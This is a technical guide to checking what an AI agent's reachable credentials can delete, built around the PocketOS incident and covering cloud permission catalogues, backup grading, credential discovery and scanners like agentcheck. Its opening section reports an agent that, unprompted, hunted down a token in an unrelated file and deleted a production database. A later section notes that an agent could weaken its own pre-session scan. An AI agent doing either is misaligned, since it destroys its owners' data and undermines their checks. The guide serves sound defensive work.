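# Checking what an AI agent's credentials can delete before the agent uses them

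## How a token made for domain names came to delete a production database

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and call online services without a person carrying out each step. To call a service, it needs a credential, a secret such as an API token, access key or database password that the service accepts as proof of who is calling. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a service offers to other programs.) Many credentials permit far more than their owners intended, including deleting a company's data. Before the agent uses the credentials it can reach, a checking tool tries to identify which of them could destroy stored data and tells the user.

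PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date the AI Incident Database gives, an agent used one of the company's tokens to delete its production database. PocketOS had not known that the token could do this.

### The deletion and the recovery

Most of the public record comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put on X the next day. The agent belonged to Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before moving them to production, the version customers use. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which the hosting company Railway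 keeps a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses customers use to reach a service) through Railway's command-line tool. He writes that he had no idea it also covered the rest of the API, including `volumeDelete`, and that Railway gave no warning of this during token creation. He says PocketOS would never have stored the token had the company known.

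Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He writes that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

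Railway was able to restore the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane's Sunday announcement that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, a figure Cooper confirmed to ABC News. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's recovery post to Monday, 27 April, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. The 30 minutes began when the two men made contact, and PocketOS had been without its data for about two days. It is unclear when Cooper first knew, because Crane quotes an early public reply from him in the original post but later in the same post complains that he had not responded in public.

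Railway does not dispute the request, and Abdelwahab prints the same command in the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume they are supposed to protect, and he quotes a sentence from its documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes them all. Railway published that sentence before the incident, and its later guide to its Postgres databases repeats the warning and adds that backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself. Abdelwahab gives a milder account. He says that the old API route cascaded the deletion to the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

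Some copy must have survived, because the data was recovered, but neither side has specified which. The accounts are compatible if Crane means copies that a customer can restore and Railway means copies that its own staff can restore. Crane's meaning is safer for judging what a token can destroy, because customers can't plan around a copy that they don't know exists and can't reach.

They disagree more about who was responsible. Crane blames Cursor for an agent that broke its own safety rules, and Railway for an API that deletes without confirmation and for tokens that are all "effectively root", meaning unlimited. In a statement to ABC, Cooper focuses on a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions and that then called an outdated endpoint. Abdelwahab stresses that the API treated the request like one from any deployment script, but concedes that the token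 creation flow did not make the right scope obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access.

Crane overstates his case on tokens, and Railway's answer addresses only part of it. Railway already offered four kinds of access, and this token had the broadest. A customer could limit a token to one workspace or one project, but could not limit which actions an ordinary token allowed. Months later, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a community member told dimau that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

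The story calls for some caution. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which uses the case to test a method for reconstructing AI-related losses, treats it as a reported incident based on the founder's account, and notes that its evidence grade would be higher if PocketOS had kept matched records of prompts, tool calls and credentials. The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence than he thinks, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it matches what drove the earlier behaviour. The confession is still useful because it quotes a rule forbidding destructive commands to *git*, the version-control system that tracks source code. A request to a hosting company's API is not a git command, so it was up to the model to extend the rule to cover it. The main reason to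 examine the token is that no wording in a prompt changes what it permits.

Railway changed the API within a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that `volumeDelete` now performs a soft delete, so the data stays recoverable for 48 hours before Railway removes it. Deletions from Railway's dashboard already worked this way. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of the backups too. The protection may not cover wiping a volume rather than deleting it, judging by the reply in *Production Data Loss* to muckenhammer-create (2026), a customer who had replaced a database volume by mistake in May. A token like Crane's can still call `volumeDelete`, but its owner now has two days to notice the deletion.

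### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Before a service carries out a request like the agent's, it has to verify who is calling (authentication) and decide whether that caller may take the requested action (authorization). Abdelwahab describes how Railway's API has always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." A mutation is a request that changes something in GraphQL, the query language the API uses. Crane's token was so broad that, once authenticated, a request made with it faced almost no other check.

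Crane's token was a bearer secret. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for safer agent logins, describes this as a credential that works for whoever holds it, from any machine. The token therefore could not distinguish Crane from an agent that found it in his file. The paper reviews five other incidents from 2025 and 2026 and lists over-broad scope, which the PocketOS token also had, among four recurring failures. In one incident, a malicious issue in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones, because a single token covered every repository its user could access.

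Every credential acts on behalf of a principal, which is a user, role or service account. The principal for a Railway account token is the person who created it. For a workspace token, it is the workspace (a team's shared area), and Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to workspace admin access. A permission is a principal's right to perform one named action on one resource or set of resources. Crane's user evidently had permission to perform `volumeDelete` on the production volume, as one would expect of a founder.

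A scope is a limit that the issuer writes into a token, on which resources it can reach or which actions it allows. Only a scope could have given Crane's token less access than Crane had, but the token had only account scope, which removes nothing. Railway's *Public API* documentation explains that choosing "No workspace" in the creation menu produces a token tied to the whole account. This option gives the broadest access available, although its label sounds like no access.

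Large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services also use policies, documents that record which actions are allowed or denied, on which resources and under which conditions. A tool can read a policy and work out what a credential can delete. Railway's token documentation mentions no such document for an account token, so PocketOS would have had to work this out from the type of token and its user's role.

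A token can have fewer permissions than the person using it. In the Railway forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, the customer brezzy1337 had a token that could read everything and create services, but every attempt to delete a service failed with "Not Authorized". The same customer could delete services from the dashboard. A Railway employee concluded that the token must be an OAuth token, which lets an outside application act for a user within limits the user has approved. Deleting with it would have required an admin scope. A personal API token skips that check and would have deleted the service, because the customer had an admin role.

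### From one token to a full check

The crudest way to learn whether a token can delete a volume is to try, and that is in effect how PocketOS learned. A capability probe is a query that finds out whether a credential may perform an action, without performing it. Probing is only one part of the work. A full check runs in this order:

1. **List the dangerous actions.** These are the calls and commands that remove data or remove the means of recovering it. `volumeDelete` qualified on both counts.
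2. **Find the credentials.** The tool searches every place from which the agent could pick one up.
3. **Ask what each credential may do.** It can read the token's scope, compute an answer from the provider's policies, or send a capability probe.
4. **Follow indirect routes.** A credential that cannot delete a database may still be able to obtain another that can.
5. **Reach a verdict.** Some answers will be missing or will conflict, and the tool has to decide what to report anyway.
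6. **Warn the user**, before the agent starts work.
7. **Replace the credential** with one that fits the task more closely.

Checking the token's permissions would have revealed how broad they were, and probably would have taken only one harmless request. Railway documents a read-only query named `me`, which returns the name and email address of the token's owner. It works with an account token and fails with a workspace or project token. If it behaved in April as the documentation now describes, a reply containing Crane's name would have ruled out both of the narrower kinds. Railway also states in the documentation that an account token can perform any API action its user is authorized to perform, which for a founder presumably includes deleting his own company's volumes.

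The inference can be wrong for two reasons. The `me` query also works with an OAuth token, as an example from Railway for outside applications shows, so a reply does not reveal which kind of token the tool is holding. The customer in the forum thread had confused the same two kinds. The tool would also need the user's role, because tokens inherit their owner's access, as a reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access* explains, and not every member of a workspace has admin rights. If the tool did not account for both points, it would sometimes report that a credential can delete something when it cannot. Such false alarms seem tolerable compared with losing a production database, at least until they become frequent.

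Railway lets callers download the API's schema, the full list of its operations, and a tool could search that list for names containing "delete". This helps identify dangerous actions, but it doesn't show which of them a particular token can perform. The forum customer found `serviceDelete` in the schema, correctly typed, and still could not use it.

The search for credentials is the step most likely to have missed Crane's token. A tool that checked only the staging project's settings, or the credentials the user had knowingly given the agent, would have missed a token in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab places the token on the user's machine, while *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* says the agent searched the codebase, and this difference affects where a tool should look. In either case, the search has to cover what the agent can read, which is much more than what the user means it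 to use. Sorting tokens by purpose would also have failed, because this one was for domains and Crane believed it could affect nothing else.

Searching for indirect routes would have added nothing, since the token could delete the volume directly. A warning might well have been enough. Crane said that PocketOS would never have stored the token. He said this in hindsight, during a crisis, but he was specific that he hadn't known a token made for routine domain work could delete production volumes.

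Replacing the token with a narrower one looks harder, because Railway's documentation lists no token for domains alone. A project token would have limited the agent to one environment, but a live product's domains are presumably in production, where the volume also was. Railway describes the project token by the environment it can reach and doesn't mention any actions it blocks. The agent might therefore have deleted the same database with a project token, and the surer remedy in April was to keep the token out of any file the agent could open.

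## Which actions count as destructive

A capability probe can check only the actions on its list. If it checks only whether a credential can delete a database, its result may be correct, but the agent could still destroy data by changing a setting that wipes the database's backups. Leaving a destructive action off the list can therefore cause a false all-clear, a report that a credential cannot delete something when it can.

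The quickest way to list destructive actions is to search a provider's operations for the word "delete", as a tool could do with Railway's schema. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), that search returns many irrelevant results and misses several of the worst actions.

### Why the word "delete" is a poor guide

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers and the disks attached to them. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists more than ninety operations whose names begin with "Delete". Only two of them, `DeleteVolume` and `DeleteSnapshot`, delete a disk or a saved copy of one. Most of the others delete network settings, and `DeletePlacementGroup` deletes a rule about how servers are placed relative to each other. Some of these other operations could take a website offline, but they would not delete the stored data.

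The storage service S3 keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. A bucket can have lifecycle rules, such as one that expires objects after a set number of days. `DeleteBucketLifecycle` removes those rules, so the data lasts longer, while a "Put" operation that adds a rule expiring every object after one day could empty the bucket. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* shows that one permission, `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`, governs both operations.

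The ordinary upload permission, `s3:PutObject`, can do more harm than `s3:DeleteBucket`, which only allows deleting empty buckets. Uploading a file under an existing name replaces the old contents, and so does copying another object over it.

Searching action names for "delete" also misses other destructive actions. On RDS, AWS's managed database service, a `ModifyDBInstance` request that sets the backup retention period to zero removes all of a database's existing automated backups, according to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*. The request that destroys an encryption key is `ScheduleKeyDeletion`, which contains "deletion" but not "delete". In SQL, the language of most databases, the command that removes a table is `DROP TABLE`.

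*HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that the backup vendor HYCU has catalogued more than thirty ways to delete, corrupt or alter repository data. One is the force-push, which replaces a shared branch's history with the sender's version. A HYCU executive concedes that a correct force-push and a catastrophic one look identical at the API, which limits HYCU's own product too. A catalogue can therefore record that a credential permits force-pushes, but not whether a future one will do harm.

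### Building the catalogue

Starting from the data is safer than starting from the permission names. For each kind of store, the tool's builder asks how a caller could make the contents unreadable, for example by deleting them, overwriting them, setting them to expire, or destroying their decryption key. The builder then looks up which permission governs each of those calls.

The lookup matters because S3 operations and permissions do not match one to one. `DeleteObjects`, which deletes a batch of objects, requires the `s3:DeleteObject` permission. There is no `s3:DeleteObjects` permission, so a tool that checked for it might mistake the result for a denial.

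AWS publishes a machine-readable file of actions for each service, so much of this work can be automated. A tool can download a file, keep the actions marked `IsWrite`, and use the accompanying map from operations to permissions, though some services have no map. The files can lag behind changes by up to 24 hours. A person still has to sort the remaining actions because none of the published properties marks an action as destructive. The tool should label a new write action as unclassified until someone has reviewed it, because assuming the action is harmless could lead the tool to report credentials as safe when they aren't.

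A starting catalogue might look like this:

| Data at risk | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Kubernetes and SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets and objects | `s3:DeleteObject`, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, `s3:PutObject` (overwrite), `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` (expiry), `s3:DeleteBucket` | `storage.objects.delete`, `storage.buckets.update` (expiry), `storage.buckets.delete` | `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs/delete`, `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/blobs/write` (overwrite), `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/managementPolicies/write` (expiry), `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/delete` | No direct equivalent |
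| Volumes | `ec2:DeleteVolume` | `compute.disks.delete` | `Microsoft.Compute/disks/delete` | Kubernetes: `delete` or `deletecollection` on `persistentvolumeclaims` |
| Databases | `rds:DeleteDBInstance` | `cloudsql.instances.delete`, `cloudsql.databases.delete` | `Microsoft.Sql/servers/databases/delete` | SQL: `DROP DATABASE`, `DROP TABLE`, `TRUNCATE`, `DELETE`, `UPDATE` (overwrite) |
| Snapshots and backups | `ec2:DeleteSnapshot`, `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`, `rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup`, `rds:ModifyDBInstance` (retention set to zero) | `compute.snapshots.delete`, `cloudsql.backupRuns.delete` | `Microsoft.Compute/snapshots/delete` | Kubernetes: `delete` or `deletecollection` on `volumesnapshots` |
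| Encryption keys | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` | `cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.destroy` | `Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/keys/delete`, `Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/keys/purge/action` | No direct equivalent |

The S3, EC2 and key-management names in the AWS column follow AWS's references. A builder should check the other names, including the `rds:` ones, against each provider's current list before using them.

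The last column needs different handling. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, grants verbs, such as `delete`, on types of object. A `persistentvolumeclaim` is an application's claim on a disk, and whether deleting the claim also deletes the disk depends on a setting called the reclaim policy. Among SQL systems, MySQL has a `DROP` privilege that a tool can look for, but PostgreSQL has none for tables, so the tool has to check whether the login owns the table or its schema, or is a superuser. In either system, a database login can empty a production database without any cloud permission.

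### What provider labels and tool hints add

Providers already sort their actions into classes, but AWS has no class specifically for destructive actions. Its *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five classes: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. Write covers creating, deleting and modifying resources, so it includes `CreateBucket` and `PutObject` as well as `DeleteBucket`, `DeleteVolume` and `DeletePlacementGroup`.

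A credential with only List and Read actions can't directly delete anything, so the levels may be enough to check many credentials. They are too broad to assess the rest. For example, AWS's summary of a policy may read "Limited: Write", meaning the policy allows at least one of a service's write actions but not all of them. That description fits both a credential that can only upload photos and one that can delete every disk in the account.

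The other ready-made label comes from the agent's side, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server (a program that provides tools) can attach hints to each tool, including `destructiveHint`, which indicates whether the tool's changes are destructive or only additive. This is closer to what a check needs than AWS's Write level, because it separates adding data from destroying it. According to a post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the hint defaults to true, so a client (the application that calls the tool) should assume that a tool with no hints is destructive. Today, clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

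Many servers ship without hints, so under the cautious default a harmless tool whose author skipped them looks the same as a dangerous one. Clients also differ in how strictly they apply that default. A harder problem is that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway, which is why the specification tells clients not to trust hints unless they trust the server. When the idea was first under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers say that hints don't enforce anything, and they advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees.

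A more basic problem for a credential check is that the hints describe tools rather than tokens, and PocketOS lost its data through a token. An agent that can run shell commands can send a request to any API with any token it finds, whatever hints its other tools carry. Even an accurate `destructiveHint: true` on a shell tool doesn't show which disks the agent could delete with it. The hints could still serve as a cross-check. If a server marks a tool as non-destructive but the tool calls an operation in the catalogue, either the hint or the catalogue is wrong, and someone should find out which.

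### Grading by what the owner can get back

A catalogue that treats every entry alike would warn as loudly about a file the owner can restore with one click as about a lost production database. The difference that matters to the owner is what they can get back afterwards, and how long they have to do it. Four grades cover most cases:

- Reversible: the owner can undo the action whenever they notice it.
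- Reversible until a deadline: the provider keeps the data for a set period, as Railway now does for 48 hours after a `volumeDelete`.
- Partly recoverable: an older copy survives, and the owner loses everything that changed since.
- Final: no copy remains that the owner can restore.

The permission alone rarely determines the grade. With versioning on, S3 keeps the old version of an overwritten object, and an ordinary delete only hides the object behind a marker, so `s3:DeleteObject` is reversible. Without versioning, the deletion is final. The grade also depends on the credential's other permissions, because `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` lets a caller remove the old versions too.

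The check should also cover permissions to bypass retention locks. S3 can lock an object against deletion for a set period, but in one of its modes, governance mode, any credential with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can bypass the lock.

AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that deleted disk volumes and snapshots can be recovered from a recycle bin only if the customer has already created retention rules. A rule can cover a whole region or only resources with certain tags, and it can keep volumes for one to seven days and snapshots for up to a year. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* announced the volume support in November 2025, so older advice may assume that a deleted volume is gone. Customers can also lock a region-wide rule against changes, a feature introduced in AWS's *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022).

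A recovery deadline helps only if the owner notices the deletion in time. According to *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, AWS sends the `deleteVolume` event when a volume leaves the bin, not when it enters. An alarm triggered by this event would sound too late to restore the volume.

According to Smith, HYCU argues that recycle bins catch only deletions, so overwrites and rewritten histories leave nothing in the bin to restore. The AWS bin works this way, which is a good reason to grade overwriting separately from deleting. HYCU also warns that an agent changing 50 records a minute makes 72,000 changes a day, enough to fill a bin before its retention period ends. Whether the bin would fill depends on the product, and Smith gives no measured case.

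AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* schedules an encryption key for deletion after a waiting period, which is 30 days by default and can be shortened by the caller to seven. The owner can cancel at any point before the period ends. After that, nearly everything encrypted under the key becomes permanently unreadable. The key stops working as soon as deletion is scheduled, but the owner may not notice right away. Services often encrypt data with a secondary key that the main key protects, and AWS cautions that they may carry on normally until they next need the main key. AWS doesn't track how much data is encrypted under a key, so a tool can't look up how much would be lost.

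A tool should grade each action by the worst options the caller may choose. For deleting a key, that means a seven-day waiting period, even though the default is 30 days. The tool should also ignore the chance that the provider's staff could recover the data. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* warns that automated backups deleted along with a database can't be recovered, while its *Deleting a DB instance* advises customers who deleted one by accident to contact support, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. PocketOS got its data back with help from its provider's staff.

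Some deletions fail even when a permission allows them. According to AWS's *How do I delete Amazon EBS snapshots when deletion fails?*, EC2 blocks the deletion of a snapshot that a registered machine image still uses, or one that the separate AWS Backup service manages. Such a block can lower that snapshot's grade, unless the credential can first remove the obstacle, for instance by deregistering the image.

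### Why a database and its snapshots need a joint grade

Suppose a company runs a database on RDS with daily automated backups and one manual snapshot, taken thirty days ago. A credential with only the `rds:DeleteDBInstance` permission can delete the database and, by default, its automated backups. RDS normally takes a final snapshot first, but the caller can skip it with the `SkipFinalSnapshot` option. The deletion is partly recoverable because the manual snapshot survives, so in the worst case the company loses thirty days of data.

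A credential that holds only `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot` looks even safer, because it can delete the manual snapshot but not the running database or its automated backups.

A credential with both permissions can destroy all of the company's data. A tool that graded each permission separately and used the worse result would report a possible loss of only a month of data.

The tool should grade how much data the owner could lose, instead of grading the action. For each database, it lists every copy the owner could restore from, including the live one, and crosses out those the credential can delete. If no copies remain, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, the owner loses whatever changed after the newest remaining copy. On RDS, the list should include automated backups replicated to another region, which RDS keeps when someone deletes the database. It should also include any read replica (a live duplicate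 that serves queries) in the same region, which RDS turns into an independent database when the original is deleted. The tool should still cross out any of these that the credential can delete separately.

The list needs an expiry date for automated backups that the caller chooses to keep, because they still expire on the old schedule. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* recommends a final snapshot because the snapshot doesn't depend on those backups.

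By the same method, encryption keys belong in the catalogue. If one key encrypts a database and all its snapshots, a single `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` request makes every copy unreadable after a delay of at least a week. At PocketOS, `volumeDelete` had much the same effect without the delay.

Two permissions that are destructive together can come from different credentials. If a key within the agent's reach can delete the database and a login in another file can delete the snapshots, the agent can do both. The tool must therefore combine the permissions of every credential the agent can find before grading any action.

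## Finding the credentials in an agent's reach and reading their scopes

A tool can combine permissions only for credentials it has found. An agent with access to a shell, the command line for running programs, normally runs as the person who started it, so it can read nearly every file that person can read and use any login they have saved. In *Agentcheck*, the launch post for a scanning tool, Bibabomas (2026) warns that the agent inherits all the cloud credentials, API keys, SSH keys and cluster logins in the user's environment, often more than the user would knowingly grant.

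The search should run in the same environment as the agent. If the agent works inside a container with its own files, scanning the user's laptop would turn up credentials the agent can't reach and miss any that someone copied into the container.

### Where credentials collect

Most credentials are in one of five kinds of place:

- Environment variables: named values that a shell passes to every program it starts. An agent can list them all with one command.
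- Dotfiles: settings files in the home folder, with names that begin with a dot. Shell startup files often contain tokens, and many command-line tools save their logins in files of their own.
- Cloud and Kubernetes configuration: AWS's command-line tool reads keys from `~/.aws/credentials`, and the Kubernetes tool `kubectl` reads `~/.kube/config`. Either file can hold several identities, such as one for staging and one for production.
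- SSH agents: programs that keep unlocked keys for remote servers in memory and use them on request. An AI agent can log in to a server this way without ever opening a key file.
- Project files: `.env` files often contain an application's database password, and old scripts can contain anything. The token that deleted PocketOS's data was in a file unrelated to the agent's task.

Providers tell users to store many credentials in these places. GitHub's setup guide for its MCP server advises storing the access token in an environment variable, and Railway's *API Cookbook* tells readers to do the same with a Railway token.

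Saved logins are easy to overlook because the user never sees a token. Running `railway login` opens a browser and then saves a session on the machine. Railway's authentication guide recommends this method for coding agents that work in a user's terminal. The source code of Railway's command-line tool shows that the login requests admin access to workspaces and projects and the ability to renew the session. A user who has never created an API token may therefore have a credential on disk nearly as broad as Crane's, although it can't exceed the user's own role or reach anything the user didn't select at login.

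A tool that checked only the credential the user meant to hand over would miss all of these. It can't rely on credentials' names either. In *API key with restricted scope*, pascal noticed that Railway's command-line tool uses the variable `RAILWAY_TOKEN` for one kind of token and `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN` for another, and took the first to be for project tokens. But the cookbook tells readers to fill `RAILWAY_TOKEN` from the page that creates account and workspace tokens, so a tool that judged by the variable's name could mistake Railway's broadest token for its narrowest.

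Searching by pattern helps find credentials in unexpected places. GitHub's classic tokens begin with `ghp_` and its newer ones with `github_pat_`, so a tool can look for those prefixes in every file the agent can read. Tokens without a distinctive prefix are harder to find because the tool has to rely on clues such as a long random string next to the word "token", which will also match plenty of harmless text. The tool should report each credential's location and kind but never print the secret, since the report could end up in the agent's input.

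### What agentcheck tests

Pringled, in *agentcheck*, documents a free, read-only tool that scans a shell and reports what an AI agent could access from it. (Pringled is the GitHub account of its developer, Thomas van Dongen.) It has six scanners:

| Scanner | What it tests | Examples of grades |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Whether there are active credentials, and whether they carry administrator-level policies | CRITICAL for root credentials, HIGH for the `AdministratorAccess` policy |
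| Google Cloud | Which account is active, and whether it is an owner or editor | HIGH for the owner of a project |
| Azure | Which subscription is active, and whether the user is an Owner or Contributor | HIGH for Owner |
| API keys | More than 100 environment variables and credential files | HIGH for an OpenAI or Stripe key |
| Kubernetes | Which context (cluster and login) is active, and whether it points to a production cluster | CRITICAL for a production cluster or wildcard permissions |
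| Local | Docker, SSH keys, Terraform configuration and `.env` files | MODERATE for access to Docker or loaded SSH keys |

CRITICAL means unrestricted access that nobody can narrow further. HIGH means confirmed access to something dangerous within one service, project or account. MODERATE means access that could do harm only after further steps, or whose direct impact is limited. LOW means the login works but the scan found no meaningful permissions.

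A fifth class, UNCERTAIN, covers checks that timed out or couldn't finish. agentcheck lists these separately and leaves them out of its total of confirmed findings.

Pringled suggests running a scan before each session through a shell alias that replaces `claude`, the command that starts Anthropic's coding agent, with `agentcheck && claude`. The `&&` starts the agent only if the scan exits without an error. But Pringled mentions a failing exit code only for the `--ci` option, so this alias may start the agent whatever the scan finds. The alias `agentcheck --ci && claude` would block the session if the scan failed. An alias also works only in the shell that defines it, so a user who opens Cursor from a desktop icon would bypass the scan.

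The `--ci` option is for build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and deploy software. By default it stops a build on any HIGH or CRITICAL finding. UNCERTAIN findings never stop a build, so a network failure that interrupts every cloud check could let a dangerous credential through. A stricter pipeline could read agentcheck's JSON output, which counts uncertain findings and skipped scanners, and stop the build if either count is above zero.

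agentcheck takes its settings from the first file it finds. It looks first at the path in the `AGENTCHECK_CONFIG` variable, then for `.agentcheck.yaml` in the current folder, then for the same file in the home folder. Whoever wrote the project also controls the file in the project's folder. A hostile project could use it to raise the failure threshold, or to add a custom check whose command runs the attacker's code. agentcheck ignores both settings, `fail_on` and `extra_tool_checks`, when they come from a project's folder.

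If agentcheck reads only the first config file it finds, an empty `.agentcheck.yaml` in a project could keep the user's settings in the home folder from loading, and the scan would skip any extra credential locations listed there. Pointing `AGENTCHECK_CONFIG` at the home file avoids this, because agentcheck checks that variable first. Even then, an agent running as the user could edit the home file and weaken the next scan.

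### Why a fatal permission can escape the scan

Many credentials can delete data without an administrator role. Administrator roles are still worth looking for, since a credential that has one can almost certainly delete data.

Suppose a developer's shell contains two credentials. The first is an AWS key whose policy allows only `rds:DeleteDBInstance` and `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`, which together could destroy every copy in the earlier RDS example. The second is an OpenAI key restricted to running models, which can cost its owner money but can't access or change the database.

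agentcheck's published policy ranks the OpenAI key HIGH. Nothing in it would clearly lift the AWS key above LOW, because the key has no administrator-level policy. The key may not even get a grade, because a policy this narrow probably doesn't allow its holder to read IAM policies (IAM is AWS's permission system). The lookup would fail, and agentcheck would report it as UNCERTAIN. In a pipeline, the OpenAI key would stop the build, and once someone removed it, the build would pass with the AWS key still in place.

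Google Cloud has the same problem. Its Cloud SQL Admin role can delete database instances but is neither owner nor editor.

Pipelines often need API keys, but the check can fail a build because keys are present. A team whose builds keep failing for this reason will be tempted to raise the threshold to CRITICAL, as Pringled's sample configuration does. An AWS `AdministratorAccess` policy would then pass, because it ranks only HIGH.

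Pringled describes the cloud and Kubernetes scanners in terms of the active account, subscription or context, but an agent can choose a different one. If a developer's active context is a staging cluster and the same kubeconfig file holds a production login, the agent can use that login by adding one option to a `kubectl` command. A tool should check every identity in the file.

Users can fill some of these gaps. agentcheck accepts extra commands, each with its own severity, and treats a successful exit as confirmed access. A team could add a command that tests for one deletion permission and exits successfully only if the credential has it.

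### Identifying a token

Once the tool has found a token, it has to identify the token's owner. Most APIs offer a read-only "who am I" call that returns the principal behind a credential, such as `GetCallerIdentity` on AWS or `me` on Railway. A successful reply also confirms that the credential works.

That principal may not be the person running the agent. Ayrey's *TruffleHog Now Analyzes Permissions Of API Keys and Passwords* gives an example in which Bob's code exposes a key that Alice created. If Bob is a junior developer and Alice runs the company's servers, an agent on Bob's laptop could have Alice's access.

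*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a more informative query for OAuth tokens. The request contains a token, and the reply can include the token's scopes, the user who authorized it, the application that requested it and its expiry date. In Richer's example, the scopes are `read write dolphin`. Each provider decides what its scope names mean, so the tool still needs the provider's documentation to tell whether `dolphin` covers deletion.

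Richer designed the query for services that receive tokens and need to decide whether to honour them. A checking tool that has merely found a token on disk is in a worse position, for three reasons:

- The server must require separate authorization for the query, to stop attackers from testing guessed tokens. The found token alone may not be enough.
- The only field the server has to return is `active`, which is true or false. It may leave the scopes out, or return only some of them depending on who sent the query. Treating a shortened list as complete could produce a false all-clear.
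- `"active": false` can mean that the token has expired or that someone has revoked it. It can also mean that the server doesn't recognize the token, or that the sender isn't allowed to inspect it.

The tool therefore shouldn't treat a token as dead because of one `false`. If a "who am I" call with the same token succeeds, the token is live, but its scopes are still unknown.

### GitHub's two kinds of token

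For its older tokens, GitHub returns the scopes, which list what the token may do, in a response header. *Scopes for OAuth apps* gives the example `X-OAuth-Scopes: repo, user`. The tool needs only the headers, so one small request is enough.

GitHub's `repo` scope gives full access to code but doesn't allow deleting a repository, which requires the separate `delete_repo` scope. An agent with only `repo` can still do serious damage with a force-push because the scope lets it write to branches, so the tool needs to map each scope to the actions in its catalogue.

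The tool also needs to recognize that some scopes include others. When a user requests both `user` and `user:email`, GitHub saves only `user`, which covers both. Users can change a token's scopes later, so the tool should read the list again at each check.

The list of scopes is an upper limit on what a token can do. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token with the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative access if its owner doesn't own the organization. The `delete_repo` scope works only on repositories that the token's owner administers. To avoid false alarms, the tool can look up the owner's role in each repository and count only those the owner administers.

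GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the user limit access to particular repositories and permissions, which makes them safer to give to an agent. They are also harder to check, because GitHub doesn't return the scope header for them. According to pkg.go.dev's *scopes* (2026), the documentation for GitHub's own scope-reading code, the code returns an empty list for a fine-grained token. The code also returns an empty list for a classic token with no scopes, which can only read public information. A tool that checked only the list could therefore approve a fine-grained token that can administer every repository in a company.

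The prefix resolves this, since only fine-grained tokens begin with `github_pat_`. According to GitHub (2026), its MCP server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and relies on the API to refuse what the token may not do. That works for a tool list, where the worst result of a wrong guess is a tool that fails, but a safety check should report a fine-grained token's permissions as unknown.

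There are partial ways around the missing header. GitHub (2023) introduced the `x-accepted-github-permissions` header, which lists the permissions that an API call requires. For listing a project's collaborators, it gives either write access to repository projects or admin access to organization projects. The header doesn't show which permissions the token has, but if the call succeeds on private data, the token must have at least one of the listed sets. Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the code-review tool now tests a token by calling an endpoint that requires the permissions the tool needs.

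An organization can list the fine-grained tokens that have access to it, along with each one's permissions and expiry date, using a call described in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for personal access tokens*. Only a GitHub App (an integration with its own identity and permissions) can make the call, so a developer can't make it with the token they found. The sample reply identifies each token by owner, name and number but omits the secret, so if the owner has several tokens, the tool may need the user's help to match the one it found. The call also doesn't cover the owner's personal repositories.

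### What TruffleHog adds

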